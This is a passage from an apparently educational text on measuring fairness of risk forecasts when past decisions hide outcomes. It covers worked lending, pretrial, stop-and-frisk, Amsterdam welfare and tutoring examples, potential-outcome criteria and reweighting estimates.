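A risk tool used before trial usually treats a new offence as the positive outcome. If the court detains everyone the tool flags and releases everyone else, it never learns what the flagged defendants would have done if released. Its files then contain outcomes only for defendants with negative forecasts.

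Suppose the tool flags 200 of 1,000 defendants in a group, all of whom are detained, and 120 of the 800 released defendants commit an offence. The false omission rate is 120 / 800 = 15%, and the checker can compare it with the other group's. The positive predictive value is the share of the 200 detained people who would have offended if released, which could be anything from zero to 100%. The checker therefore cannot test predictive parity, the one criterion that the lender could check. Separation cannot be tested either, because both error rates also depend on the detained people's unknown outcomes. Among released defendants, the true and false positive rates are both zero because none of them was flagged, so equal rates across groups are again no evidence of separation.

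The bank and the court differ partly because of what each counts as a 1. If the court's tool forecast "safe to release" instead of "dangerous", people with a positive forecast would be released and their outcomes observed, so the checker could calculate the tool's positive predictive value. When a vendor reports predictive parity for a tool whose flags lead to detention, a reader has reason to ask where the outcomes of the flagged people came from.

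Courts seldom follow a tool so strictly. ProPublica could calculate predictive values for COMPAS because many people with higher-risk scores were free for at least some time and could be arrested again. But other people's decisions determined which of them were free.

### When earlier decisions did the selecting

Institutions often test a new forecast on old cases. A lender takes its past loans, computes what the new model would have predicted for each borrower, and compares the predictions with repayment. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that this is difficult because the evaluation data come from the same decision system the institution wants to improve. Loan officers approved some people whom the new model would decline and declined some whom it would approve. As a result, every cell in the table of predictions against repayment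 includes some people but is missing others.

Suppose the new forecast is rule S, which is positive for 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups. In group 1, past officers lent to 80% of applicants regardless of anything the forecast uses. In group 2, they relied on the same features the forecast uses, such as a long credit history, so they lent to 80% of the people who now have a positive forecast but only 20% of those with a negative one.

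Group 1 has 600 repayers, 480 with a positive forecast and 120 with a negative one. The officers lent to 384 of the 480 and 96 of the 120, so the true positive rate among borrowers is 384 / (384 + 96) = 80%, the same as among all repayers in the group. Group 2 has 320 repayers with a positive forecast and 80 with a negative one. The officers lent to 256 of the 320 and 16 of the 80, so the true positive rate among borrowers is 256 / (256 + 16), or about 94%, although the rate among all repayers in the group is 80%.

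| Rate under rule S | Group 1, applicants | Group 1, borrowers | Group 2, applicants | Group 2, borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 85.7% | 85.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| False omission rate | 27.3% | 27.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

A checker who uses the loan book would report that rule S violates separation, with gaps of 14 and 30 points, although it satisfies separation exactly among applicants. The gap in true positive rates also seems to favour group 2, which the officers treated more harshly. The officers rejected most of the repayers in group 2 whom the new forecast gets wrong, so the forecast looks better at recognising that group's repayers than it is.

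The missing outcomes don't bias the predictive values in this example because sufficiency compares people who have the same forecast, and the officers' choices within each group depended only on the forecast. Each group's borrowers with a positive forecast are therefore a random sample of its applicants with a positive forecast.

This fails when officers know something that the forecast leaves out. For example, they may have learned in interviews that some applicants had unstable jobs. Suppose they lent to 40% of group 2's non-repayers with a positive forecast instead of 80%, or 48 of 120 people. The positive predictive value among borrowers rises to 256 / 304 = 84%, close to group 1's 86%, so a real gap of 13 points almost disappears from the data. Lakkaraju and colleagues were concerned with this kind of unrecorded information, which influences both the decision and the outcome.

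Counting would have warned the checker about the difference in screening, though not about the interviews.

| | Applicants | Borrowers | Share with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, positive forecast | 560 | 448 | 80% |
| Group 1, negative forecast | 440 | 352 | 80% |
| Group 2, positive forecast | 440 | 352 | 80% |
| Group 2, negative forecast | 560 | 112 | 20% |

This requires a lender to keep the applications it refuses. Some other institutions have no equivalent record. Police files, for example, describe the people officers stopped but not the people they did not stop.

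The problem also has legal consequences. US employment law can forbid a selection procedure if another would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that comparing procedures using only observed outcomes may give the wrong answer. They say the same of the accuracy figures that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, because these figures may leave out the people who matter most, such as detained defendants who would not have offended if released.

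### How a fairness adjustment can preserve the old bias

The lender in this example might try to close the gap it sees by withdrawing the positive forecast from 48 of the 320 repayers in group 2 who have one. If the officers had lent to 80% of those 48 too, about 218 of the 272 repaying borrowers in group 2 would still have a positive forecast, which lowers the group's true positive rate among borrowers from 94% to 80%. Among all applicants, though, only 272 of the 400 repayers in group 2 would now have a positive forecast. That is 68%, compared with 80% in group 1, a gap of 12 points between rates that were equal before the change.

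*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) analyses this effect in general. Its model has the usual features, group and outcome, plus two more variables, Z and T. Z is 1 if a past decision put the person in the data with a known outcome, and T is 1 if the person belongs to the population that the new rule will cover. In lending, T is 1 for every applicant and Z is 1 only for past borrowers. A developer who applies the method of Hardt and colleagues to the available data equalises the groups' true positive rates among people with Z = 1, but the rates that matter legally or to the public are presumably those among people with T = 1. Kallus and Zhou call the gap between groups that remains among people with T = 1 "residual unfairness".

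Let Δ be the true positive rate in the target population minus the rate in the data, for a given group and cutoff. If the adjustment has made the two groups' rates equal in the data, then

true gap between groups a and b = Δ for group a − Δ for group b

In the example, Δ is zero for group 1 and −12 points for group 2, which gives the 12-point gap against group 2.

The sign of the gap depends on what Kallus and Zhou call "disparate benefit of the doubt". A lender gives a group the benefit of the doubt if it lends even to creditworthy members with low scores. The creditworthy borrowers in the data then have a wide range of scores, much like the group's creditworthy applicants. If the lender demands high scores from another group, the data include only that group's high-scoring creditworthy members. Most of them score above even a fairly high cutoff, so that cutoff appears to accept most of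 the group's creditworthy members. When the lender applies this cutoff to new applicants, it rejects creditworthy people with lower scores, as the old policy did.

In the clearest case, the past policy favoured, among creditworthy applicants, high scorers in the harshly screened group and low scorers in the other. Kallus and Zhou prove that any cutoff rule adjusted for equal opportunity on such data is either fair or biased against the harshly screened group. But a lender that wants to be repaid will tend to prefer high scorers in both groups. For that more realistic case, they prove that the adjusted rule still disadvantages the harshly screened group if screening distorted that group's true positive rate more than the other's at every cutoff in the relevant range.

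Their simulated loan example shows that this can happen without a hostile lender. It has 100,000 applicants in two equally large groups, one with more bank accounts on average and the other with more missed payments. The past lender approved each applicant with a probability equal to the applicant's actual chance of repaying, and the developer has the best possible score that ignores group. Even so, any rule adjusted to give both groups the same true positive rate among past borrowers, at a rate between 58% and 95%, puts the disadvantaged group at a further disadvantage among applicants. Members of that group generally have a lower chance of repaying, so the past lender left out more of its creditworthy people.

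The direction of the bias can depend on small details of how people were screened out. Kallus and Zhou took data on credit card holders and removed those in the lowest tenth by income. Adjusting on the remaining data produced rules that disadvantaged people below the median age of about 32. When they instead removed the lowest tenth by income per dependent, the rules disadvantaged the older group, because older people in the data had higher incomes but also larger households. A checker who knows only that low-income customers are missing may therefore not be able to tell which group an adjustment would hurt.

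Missing data do not cause this problem if selection depended only on group. If the officers had lent to a random 80% of group 1 and a random 20% of group 2, the rates among borrowers would be correct for each group, apart from sampling error, even though group 2 would be badly underrepresented. The problem arises when selection also depends on differences between people in the same group, as it does in nearly every real screening process.

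### Stop-and-frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou tested the argument on police data. New York's stop, question and frisk programme let officers stop people on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than an arrest requires. Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011 and found no evidence of a crime in about 90% of the stops. The programme led to a federal lawsuit over racial discrimination.

The researchers used stops for suspected criminal possession of a weapon to train a model to predict that a search would find no weapon. They then imagined the police using this model to choose whom to stop across the city. A positive outcome here means innocence, so a false negative is an innocent person whom the model selects for a search. They adjusted the model once for equal opportunity and once for full separation, using only the stop data. Finally, they estimated the error rates in the city's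 population.

| | Equal opportunity: innocent people targeted | Separation: innocent people targeted | Separation: people with a weapon missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop data, every group | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| City, Black | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| City, Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| City, White Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| City, other groups | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| City, White non-Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 22% |

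Both adjusted models are fair on the stop data but not across the city's population. With the equal-opportunity adjustment, an innocent White Hispanic person would be nearly twice as likely to be searched as an innocent White non-Hispanic person. The full adjustment narrows the gap, partly because it makes more of the model's choices random. It also misses a larger share of weapon carriers among White non-Hispanic people than in any other group.

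Benefit of the doubt works differently in policing than in lending, because people enter the police data through the harsh decision, being stopped. If officers stop members of one group only when they look very suspicious, the innocent people in that group's records look more suspicious than the group's innocent members overall. A cutoff that avoids flagging most of the innocent people in the records will therefore avoid flagging an even larger share of the group's innocent members overall. A group whose members are stopped on slight suspicion gets no such advantage.

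The city figures are estimates that depend on strong assumptions. Nobody knows which New Yorkers were carrying weapons unless an officer searched them. Kallus and Zhou used census data to reweight the stops to match the city's population by race and police precinct. This assumes that, within a precinct and racial group, the remaining features are as common among people officers stopped as among everyone else. Those features include the officers' recorded reasons for suspicion, which don't exist for people they never stopped. Kallus and Zhou mention that the judge in the lawsuit saw some of these reasons, such as "furtive movement", as possible proxies for discrimination. The method also assumes ignorability, meaning that among people with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to the outcome. That assumption would fail if an officer noticed a bulge under a jacket and didn't record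 it. The study is therefore good evidence that an adjustment can fail outside the data it was made on, but weaker evidence about how large the failure would have been in New York.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam ran into these problems with a live system called Smart Check, which flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, but privacy law prevented the city from sharing its records, so the newsroom had the city run tests on them. The original model's results by citizenship were as follows.

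| Rate for the original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged, among those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Warranted investigation, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The error rates suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the predictive values suggest the opposite. Before choosing between them, a checker should find out whose outcomes the data include. The rates imply that 47% of the Dutch people in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch people warranted investigation, and more than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy". In the city's ordinary process, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. So the table probably describes people the city had already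 chosen to investigate, and its error rates may not hold for ordinary applicants.

The city also tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications that the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. For applications it did not flag, Lighthouse Reports counted a correct negative when caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate. The evidence for the two rows of the four-cell table was therefore of very different quality. An irregular application that both the caseworkers and the model missed would count as a correct negative.

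Live use had the same imbalance. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, enforcement staff checked every flagged application, while the others went through ordinary processing unless a member of staff referred them. The positive predictive value can be calculated from the checks on flagged applications, but the false positive rate also requires the number of unflagged people who had done nothing wrong, and unflagged people usually weren't checked.

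Amsterdam's preferred measure partly avoids this difficulty. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it aimed for each group to have the same share of wrongly flagged people among all its applicants. Calculating this share requires outcomes only for flagged applications, plus each group's total number of applications. But the measure can't show whether the model overlooks more irregular applications in one group than in another.

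By this measure, the original model was biased against people with a migration background when the city tested it on recent applications. The city changed how much weight each group's past cases carried and retrained the model, and most of the difference disappeared. It then piloted the new model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias was now in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Women were also 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model flagged more people than the city had intended, and the city ended the pilot in November 2023.

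The city's analysis had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The new model's errors thus fell on the same groups, as one would expect from Kallus and Zhou's theory. But the original model, trained on the same investigations, had the opposite bias, and Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias reversed. The cutoff was probably too low for a population with far fewer irregular applications than the training data, and the applicants may also have changed. Reinvestigating randomly chosen unflagged applications, again without consequences for the applicants, would have shown how many irregular cases the model and the caseworkers had both missed in each group.

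## When the decision itself changes the outcome

A school that assigns tutors to struggling pupils learns everyone's exam result, so it can fill in all four cells of the table, but some pupils pass because of the tutoring. The same thing happens wherever an institution uses a forecast to direct help or supervision. If the help works, some people whom the forecast correctly marked as at risk will look like false positives.

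### Separation and sufficiency under a baseline decision

For the school, unlike the lender, Y = 1 is the bad outcome and means a pupil fails. D = 1 means the pupil gets a tutor. A positive forecast flags a pupil as likely to fail, and a false positive is a flagged pupil who would have passed.

Each pupil has two potential outcomes: Y^0, the result without a tutor, and Y^1, the result with one. The school records Y^1 for tutored pupils and Y^0 for everyone else. Replacing the recorded outcome with Y^0 gives new versions of the three criteria:

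- Counterfactual separation, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y^0: among pupils who would fail without a tutor, the forecast flags the same share of each group, and likewise among pupils who would pass.
- Counterfactual sufficiency, Y^0 ⊥ A | Ŷ: among pupils with the same forecast, the same share of each group would fail without a tutor.
- Counterfactual predictive parity: the same condition, but only for flagged pupils.

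Papers also differ in what they mean by "counterfactual predictive parity". Coston and colleagues use the term for both halves of sufficiency. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) apply it to college admissions, where it means that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. Their version concerns decisions rather than forecasts and uses Y^1, the outcome if admitted.

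The decision D = 0 is called the baseline, and it should be the decision under which the institution wants to know the risk. Often this means doing nothing. Mishler and colleagues note that child welfare staff must investigate whenever a child seems to be in danger, whether or not the investigation is likely to help, so they need to know the risk if no one investigates. For a court, the baseline is release. In lending, only Y^1 makes sense, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. The baseline has to be specific, since "no tutor" could mean no help at all or the usual homework club.

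A school that wants to help the pupils at greatest risk can use Y^0, the outcome without a tutor. If it wants to send tutors where they make the most difference, it also needs Y^1, the outcome with a tutor, because some pupils would fail even with one.

Recorded outcomes can make a perfect forecast look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine a class where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and every tutored boy passes. Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without a tutor, the forecast flags exactly those 80 pupils, and 20 of the flagged boys get tutors. Of the 80 boys who then pass, 20 had been flagged, so the boys' recorded false positive rate is 25%, while the girls' is zero. Someone checking the forecast might conclude that it is biased against boys, although it correctly predicted how every pupil would do without a tutor.

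### How a forecast can look fair and miss more pupils in one group

Mishler and colleagues work through the opposite case. In their simulated school district, 40% of minority pupils and 20% of majority pupils would fail without a tutor. Of these pupils, 60% in the minority group and 40% in the majority group already have one. A new forecast satisfies separation on recorded outcomes because, in both groups, it flags 80% of the pupils who fail and 10% of those who pass.

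Suppose each group has 1,000 pupils, and half of those who would fail without a tutor would pass with one.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail without a tutor | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, have a tutor | 240 | 80 |
| Pass because of the tutor | 120 | 40 |
| Fail anyway, with or without a tutor | 280 | 160 |
| Flagged among those who fail (80%) | 224 | 128 |
| Flagged among those who pass because of the tutor (10%) | 12 | 4 |
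| Share of pupils in need whom the forecast flags | 236 / 400 = 59% | 132 / 200 = 66% |

The last row is the true positive rate measured against Y^0. Each pupil rescued by a tutor has a 10% chance of being flagged instead of 80%, so in general

rate of finding pupils in need = 0.8 − 0.7 × (share tutored) × (effectiveness of tutoring)

As tutoring becomes more effective, the forecast gets worse at identifying pupils who need it, and the gap between the groups grows. If tutoring always works, the rates are 38% for the minority and 52% for the majority.

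If the school then tutors exactly the pupils the forecast flags, these rates become the shares of pupils in need who get help. With fully effective tutoring, the share would fall from 60% to 38% for minority pupils, because they had received more help in the past, and rise from 40% to 52% for majority pupils.

For this calculation, we assume that tutoring is equally effective in both groups and that, among pupils in need, those with tutors are no more or less likely to benefit than those without. We also assume that tutoring never causes a pupil to fail, which keeps the false positive rate measured against Y^0 at 10% in both groups. Finally, we assume that the forecast is unrelated to Y^0 once we know a pupil's group and recorded result, so it flags rescued pupils at the same rate as pupils who would have passed anyway.

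The last assumption is the most doubtful. Mishler and colleagues say it would hold for a very good forecast of the recorded result. But rescued pupils probably have weaker earlier grades than other pupils who pass, so a forecast based on grades would flag a larger share of them. Suppose it flagged 45% of rescued pupils while still flagging 10% of all pupils who pass. At 50% effectiveness, it would flag 69.5% of minority pupils in need and 73% of majority pupils in need, a much smaller gap. But it would flag only 3% of the minority pupils who would pass without help, compared with about 8% in the majority. Counterfactual separation would still fail, mostly because the false positive rates differ.

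### When parity on recorded outcomes carries over

Coston and colleagues proved that a forecast that satisfies a criterion on recorded outcomes also satisfies the counterfactual version if and only if a "balance condition" specific to that criterion holds. The proofs assume little more than that some people in every relevant category went without help, and they hold even if unrecorded factors influenced who got help.

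For predictive parity, the formula requires that, among people with a positive forecast, help prevented a bad outcome for the same share of each group, after subtracting any bad outcomes it caused. Suppose 70% of flagged pupils in each group fail, so predictive parity holds on the record. If tutors prevented failure for another 20% of flagged pupils in one group but only 5% in the other, then 90% and 75% would have failed without tutors. Full sufficiency also requires this for people with a negative forecast.

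The condition for separation is that when people whom help rescued from failing are counted as fails, the true positive rate changes by the same amount in both groups, and so does the false positive rate. These changes depend on how many people were rescued and how often the forecast had flagged them. In the tutoring example, the condition fails because tutors rescued 30% of the minority pupils in need but 20% of the majority pupils in need. It would hold if tutoring were 50% effective for minority pupils and 75% effective for majority pupils, because tutors would then rescue 30% of those in need in each group. The forecast would flag 59% of pupils in need in both groups, but this match would be a coincidence.

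Coston and colleagues also give simpler conditions that guarantee balance. For predictive parity, it is enough that, among people with the same forecast, the groups receive help equally often, both overall and at each value of Y^0, and would do equally well with it. The conditions for separation are stricter and include equal base rates for both Y and Y^0. They are unlikely to hold if officials treat groups differently at the same level of risk, or if help works better for one group. Balance is still possible without them, but Coston and colleagues see no reason to expect it.

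### A correction that created a gap

To show that this matters for fairness adjustments, Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people, each with a known Y^0 and Y^1. The baseline risk was 40% in both groups, and treatment cut it by 90% for everyone. The groups differed only in their treatment rates, which were 71% in one and 40% in the other.

They started with a score trained to predict Y^0 and used a version of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method to equalise its error rates on recorded outcomes. Because the forecast is a score, the false positive rate here is the average score among people with a good outcome, and the false negative rate is the average of one minus the score among people with a bad outcome.

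| Error rate | More-treated group, before | More-treated group, after | Less-treated group, before | Less-treated group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative, recorded outcome | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| False positive, recorded outcome | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| False negative, Y^0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| False positive, Y^0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Before the correction, the error rates that matter, those measured against Y^0, were equal across groups. The correction closed a two-point gap in the recorded false negative rates but opened gaps of six and four points in the rates measured against Y^0. It also made the score worse at recognising people at risk in both groups, especially in the group that had received less treatment. If officials used the corrected score to allocate treatment, they would probably worsen the earlier inequality.

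The simulation shows that such harm is possible, but its size depends on an unusually powerful treatment and a large difference in who received it. Coston and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on their child welfare data, where the recorded base rates and error rates were already balanced by race.

### Once the forecast is in use

An institution adopts a forecast to change its decisions, and those decisions change the recorded outcomes. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) show in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that a forecast can therefore stop satisfying separation or sufficiency even if the people it covers stay the same. Researchers call forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict "performative".

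Suppose the school with 50% effective tutoring starts giving tutors to exactly the pupils the forecast flags. In the minority, the forecast flags 236 of the 400 pupils in need, and 118 of them now pass. That leaves 282 failures in the group, of which the forecast had flagged 118, or 42%. The same calculation for the majority gives 66 of 134, or 49%.

| Rate | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded true positive rate before use | 80% | 80% |
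| Recorded true positive rate in use | 42% | 49% |
| Recorded false positive rate before use | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded false positive rate in use | 25% | 17% |
| True positive rate against Y^0, before and in use | 59% | 66% |
| False positive rate against Y^0, before and in use | 10% | 10% |

The forecast flags the same pupils as before, but it no longer satisfies separation when measured against the recorded outcomes. It also looks much less accurate, because each pupil whom tutoring kept from failing counts as a false positive. If tutoring always worked, no flagged pupil would fail, and the recorded true positive rate would be zero in both groups.

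Mishler and Dalmasso give an example in which an effort to help a disadvantaged group causes a violation of sufficiency. A lender forecasts from income alone whether applicants will become homeowners, so here Y = 1 is a good outcome. The forecast is negative for all low-income applicants. At first, 30% of low-income applicants get a loan, and about 45% of low-income applicants in each group become homeowners. If loan officers respond to the forecast by lending to 80% of low-income applicants in the disadvantaged group, about 71% of that group's low-income applicants become homeowners. The false omission rates are then 71% for the disadvantaged group and 45% for the other, so sufficiency fails.

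A forecast that satisfies either criterion at training may violate it after deployment, because the rates may change, and the criterion fails if they change differently across groups. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) overstates Mishler and Dalmasso's result by describing it as proof that the forecast must violate the criterion. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of performative forecasting, says more cautiously that this can happen.

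Rates measured against Y^0, the outcome a pupil would have without a tutor, stay the same because the decision to assign a tutor does not change Y^0. A checker can therefore compare these rates before and after the system is deployed, although Y^0 is unknown after deployment for every pupil who gets a tutor. The population must also stay the same for the rates to be stable. If tutored pupils return the next year with better study habits, their new Y^0 reflects the earlier help.

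Lending can change future applicants in this way, since repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending policies that give different weights to fairness, judging each by the population it produces. A policy that costs the lender more on today's data can turn out better for both the lender and the worse-off group. When fairness means reducing the burden on the worse-off group, this happens if lending to members on whom the lender would just break even leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them would. In an analysis based on credit scores, policies that gave fairness only a small weight were worse for both the lender and the worse-off group than some fairer policy.

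Results can improve for the lender without improving for borrowers. If the lender's loss counts only mistaken forecasts, it can fall when applicants become less likely to repay, because some of them are then easier to classify correctly.

### The conflict between criteria remains

Separation and sufficiency still conflict when Y^0 replaces Y, because the same formulas apply with the base rates of Y^0. Suppose that, in both groups, a new forecast flags 80% of the pupils who would fail without a tutor and 10% of those who would pass. It satisfies counterfactual separation but violates counterfactual predictive parity, because 84% of the flagged minority pupils (320 of 380) would fail without a tutor, compared with 67% of the flagged majority pupils (160 of 240).

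Mishler and colleagues prefer separation because decisions based on a forecast that satisfies it can satisfy it too. Suppose officials base their decisions only on the forecast and on other information that, among people with the same Y^0, is unrelated to both group and forecast. Counterfactual separation then guarantees that people with the same Y^0 get help equally often in each group. Sufficiency does not guarantee this. The argument is weaker if officials have a lot of other information that is related to group, as teachers and caseworkers usually do.

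*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that decisions can shift the recorded base rates. This can hide the conflict between separation and sufficiency without resolving it. Suppose 40% of minority pupils and 20% of other pupils would fail without tutoring. If tutoring always works and the school tutors only half of the minority pupils who would otherwise fail, 20% of each group fails. A forecast could then satisfy both criteria on recorded outcomes. But the rates of failure without tutoring would still differ, so no imperfect forecast could satisfy both counterfactual separation and counterfactual sufficiency.

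### Principal fairness

Two defendants with the same Y^0 may respond differently to detention. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that a fair decision-maker should treat people alike if the decision would affect them in the same way. Their criterion, principal fairness, requires the decision to be independent of group membership among people who share both potential outcomes: D ⊥ A | Y^0, Y^1.

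Let D = 1 mean detention and Y = 1 a new crime. The two potential outcomes divide defendants into four types, which statisticians call principal strata. "Safe" defendants would not offend either way, and "dangerous" ones would offend either way. "Preventable" cases would offend only if released, and "backlash" cases only if detained. Imai and Jiang give this example, with 500 people in each group:

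| Type | Group A, detained | Group B, detained |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Preventable | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Backlash | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Safe | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The judge detains the same share of each type in both groups, so principal fairness holds, but the decision violates counterfactual separation. Among people who would offend if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in group A (66%) and 160 of 260 in group B (62%), because a larger share of them are dangerous in group A. The gap is wider when measured with recorded outcomes. Among people who actually committed a new crime, 60% in group A and 50% in group B had been detained.

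If nobody could offend while detained, Y^1 would be zero for everyone and the two criteria would be equivalent. Imai and Jiang reject this simplification because some people in their court data committed new crimes while detained. They also mention lending, where a loan can improve one household's finances and damage another's.

The drawback of principal fairness is that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Even a perfect experiment that detained people at random would show only what share offend if released and what share offend if detained. Suppose these shares are 40% and 10%. The population could be 10% dangerous, 30% preventable and 60% safe, or it could be 40% preventable, 10% backlash and 50% safe, with no dangerous people. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) therefore places principal fairness in the third and most demanding layer of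 causal questions, which concern the joint distribution of potential outcomes. Questions that need only the separate distribution of each outcome belong to the second layer.

Imai and Jiang avoid the problem by making two assumptions. One is ignorability, applied to both potential outcomes. The other is monotonicity, which means that detention never causes anyone to offend. This rules out backlash, so only the first of the two populations above is possible.

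Their own example includes backlash cases, which the monotonicity assumption rules out. If a checker knew the exact shares of people who would offend under each decision and applied the formulas that assume monotonicity, the detention rate for safe people would appear to be 29% in group A and 25% in group B. The true rate is 20% in both groups, so the checker would report a violation that does not exist.

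Researchers have nevertheless applied principal fairness to real decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) uses it to study whether giving judges a pretrial risk score makes their decisions fairer. The paper compares the largest gap between groups within each type, with and without the score. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) extends the approach to teachers' advice on school tracks, and relies on ignorability and other assumptions to get a single estimate of each gap.

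### Effects on the people concerned

Nilforoshan and colleagues object that imposing these criteria on decisions can hurt the people they are meant to protect. They consider a college with a limited number of places, where Y^1 is whether an applicant would graduate if admitted. The people judging its admissions policy all value both graduation and diversity, but they weigh diversity differently. For almost every possible population, in a precise mathematical sense, if a policy satisfies either counterfactual separation or principal fairness, there is another that they would all prefer. In the paper's simulation of 100,000 applicants, an alternative policy produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

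An efficient policy admits the applicants most likely to graduate within each group, using one cutoff per group. Requiring equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate ties the two cutoffs together, and the number of places then fixes both. With both cutoffs fixed, the admission rates among applicants who would not graduate match only by chance. The same argument applies to ordinary separation. Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding, and an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it, but Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that none can in some common situations where the disadvantaged group has a lower average chance of graduating.

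The theorem assumes that only graduation and diversity matter. Someone who thinks unequal error rates are themselves an injustice could accept less of both. The theorem also applies to policies that must meet a criterion exactly, not to checks that only measure the rates.

Zezulka and Genin warn that a forecast can satisfy a potential-outcome criterion even if no one has tested whether using it will reduce inequality. They studied Swiss records from 2003 on roughly 100,000 unemployed people, in which 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men became long-term unemployed. They then simulated a policy of using risk forecasts to decide who would enter job programmes. Requiring the forecasts to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity made the programmes less effective at reducing both long-term unemployment and the gap between women and men. Choosing programmes by each person's predicted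 outcome under each option worked better than relying on risk scores. The results are simulated and depend on estimated programme effects, but they give an institution a reason to forecast how its decisions will change the gap in outcomes, as well as to check the error rates of its forecasts.

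## Estimating the criteria with missing outcomes

A lender's records don't show how many refused applicants would have repaid, and a school's records don't show how many tutored pupils would have failed without a tutor. An auditor can sometimes estimate these numbers from similar people whose outcomes are known, from differences between the officials who made the decisions, or from decisions made at random. Each method relies on weaker assumptions than the one before but needs data that are harder to get.

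### Reweighting the people with known outcomes

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from one group, half with a long credit history and half with a short one.

| Credit history | Applicants | Funded | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| Short | 500 | 100 | 50 |

The lender is considering a forecast that is positive for everyone with a long history and negative for everyone else. Among past borrowers, its true positive rate is 300 / 350, or 86%. This overestimates the rate among all applicants, because people with short histories make up half of the applicants but only a fifth of the borrowers. The data on borrowers therefore leave out most of the applicants who would repay despite a negative forecast.

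Reweighting corrects for this by letting each borrower stand for several applicants. The lender funded 80% of people with long histories, so each of these borrowers counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 applicants. It funded 20% of people with short histories, so each of these counts as 5. The estimated number of repayers among all applicants is

300 / 0.8 + 50 / 0.2 = 375 + 250 = 625.

| Rate | Among borrowers | Estimated for all applicants |
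|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 300 / 350 = 86% | 375 / 625 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 150 = 67% | 125 / 375 = 33% |
| Positive predictive value | 300 / 400 = 75% | 375 / 500 = 75% |
| False omission rate | 50 / 100 = 50% | 250 / 500 = 50% |

The checker does the same calculation for the other group and compares the results.

The estimate depends on ignorability, which means that among applicants with the same length of credit history, those who got a loan must be as likely to repay as those who didn't. Suppose loan officers interviewed the applicants with short histories and turned away the less reliable ones, so that only 30% of the 400 they refused would have repaid. The group would then have 375 + 50 + 120 = 545 repayers, and the true positive rate would be 69%. The lender's records would be the same as before, so no calculation based on them could reveal the mistake.

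The estimate also requires overlap, often called positivity, meaning that every kind of applicant must have had some chance of getting a loan. If the lender had funded nobody with a short history, there would be no repayment outcomes from which to estimate those of the 500 people in that category. Very low chances are also a problem. If the lender had funded only five of the 500, each would count as 100 applicants, and the estimated true positive rate would be 65% if two of the five repaid and 56% if three did. Overlap has to hold in both groups, since an estimate for one is of little use without an estimate for the other.

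### Verification bias

In this example, both the forecast and the past loan decisions depended only on credit history, so the predictive values among borrowers were correct but the error rates were badly wrong. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA is above some level, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about cancer in men below that level. They can calculate what share of men with a positive test have cancer, but not what share of cancers the test finds.

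Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that works like the lending calculation. It takes the share with the disease among verified patients with a given test result and applies that share to unverified patients with the same result.

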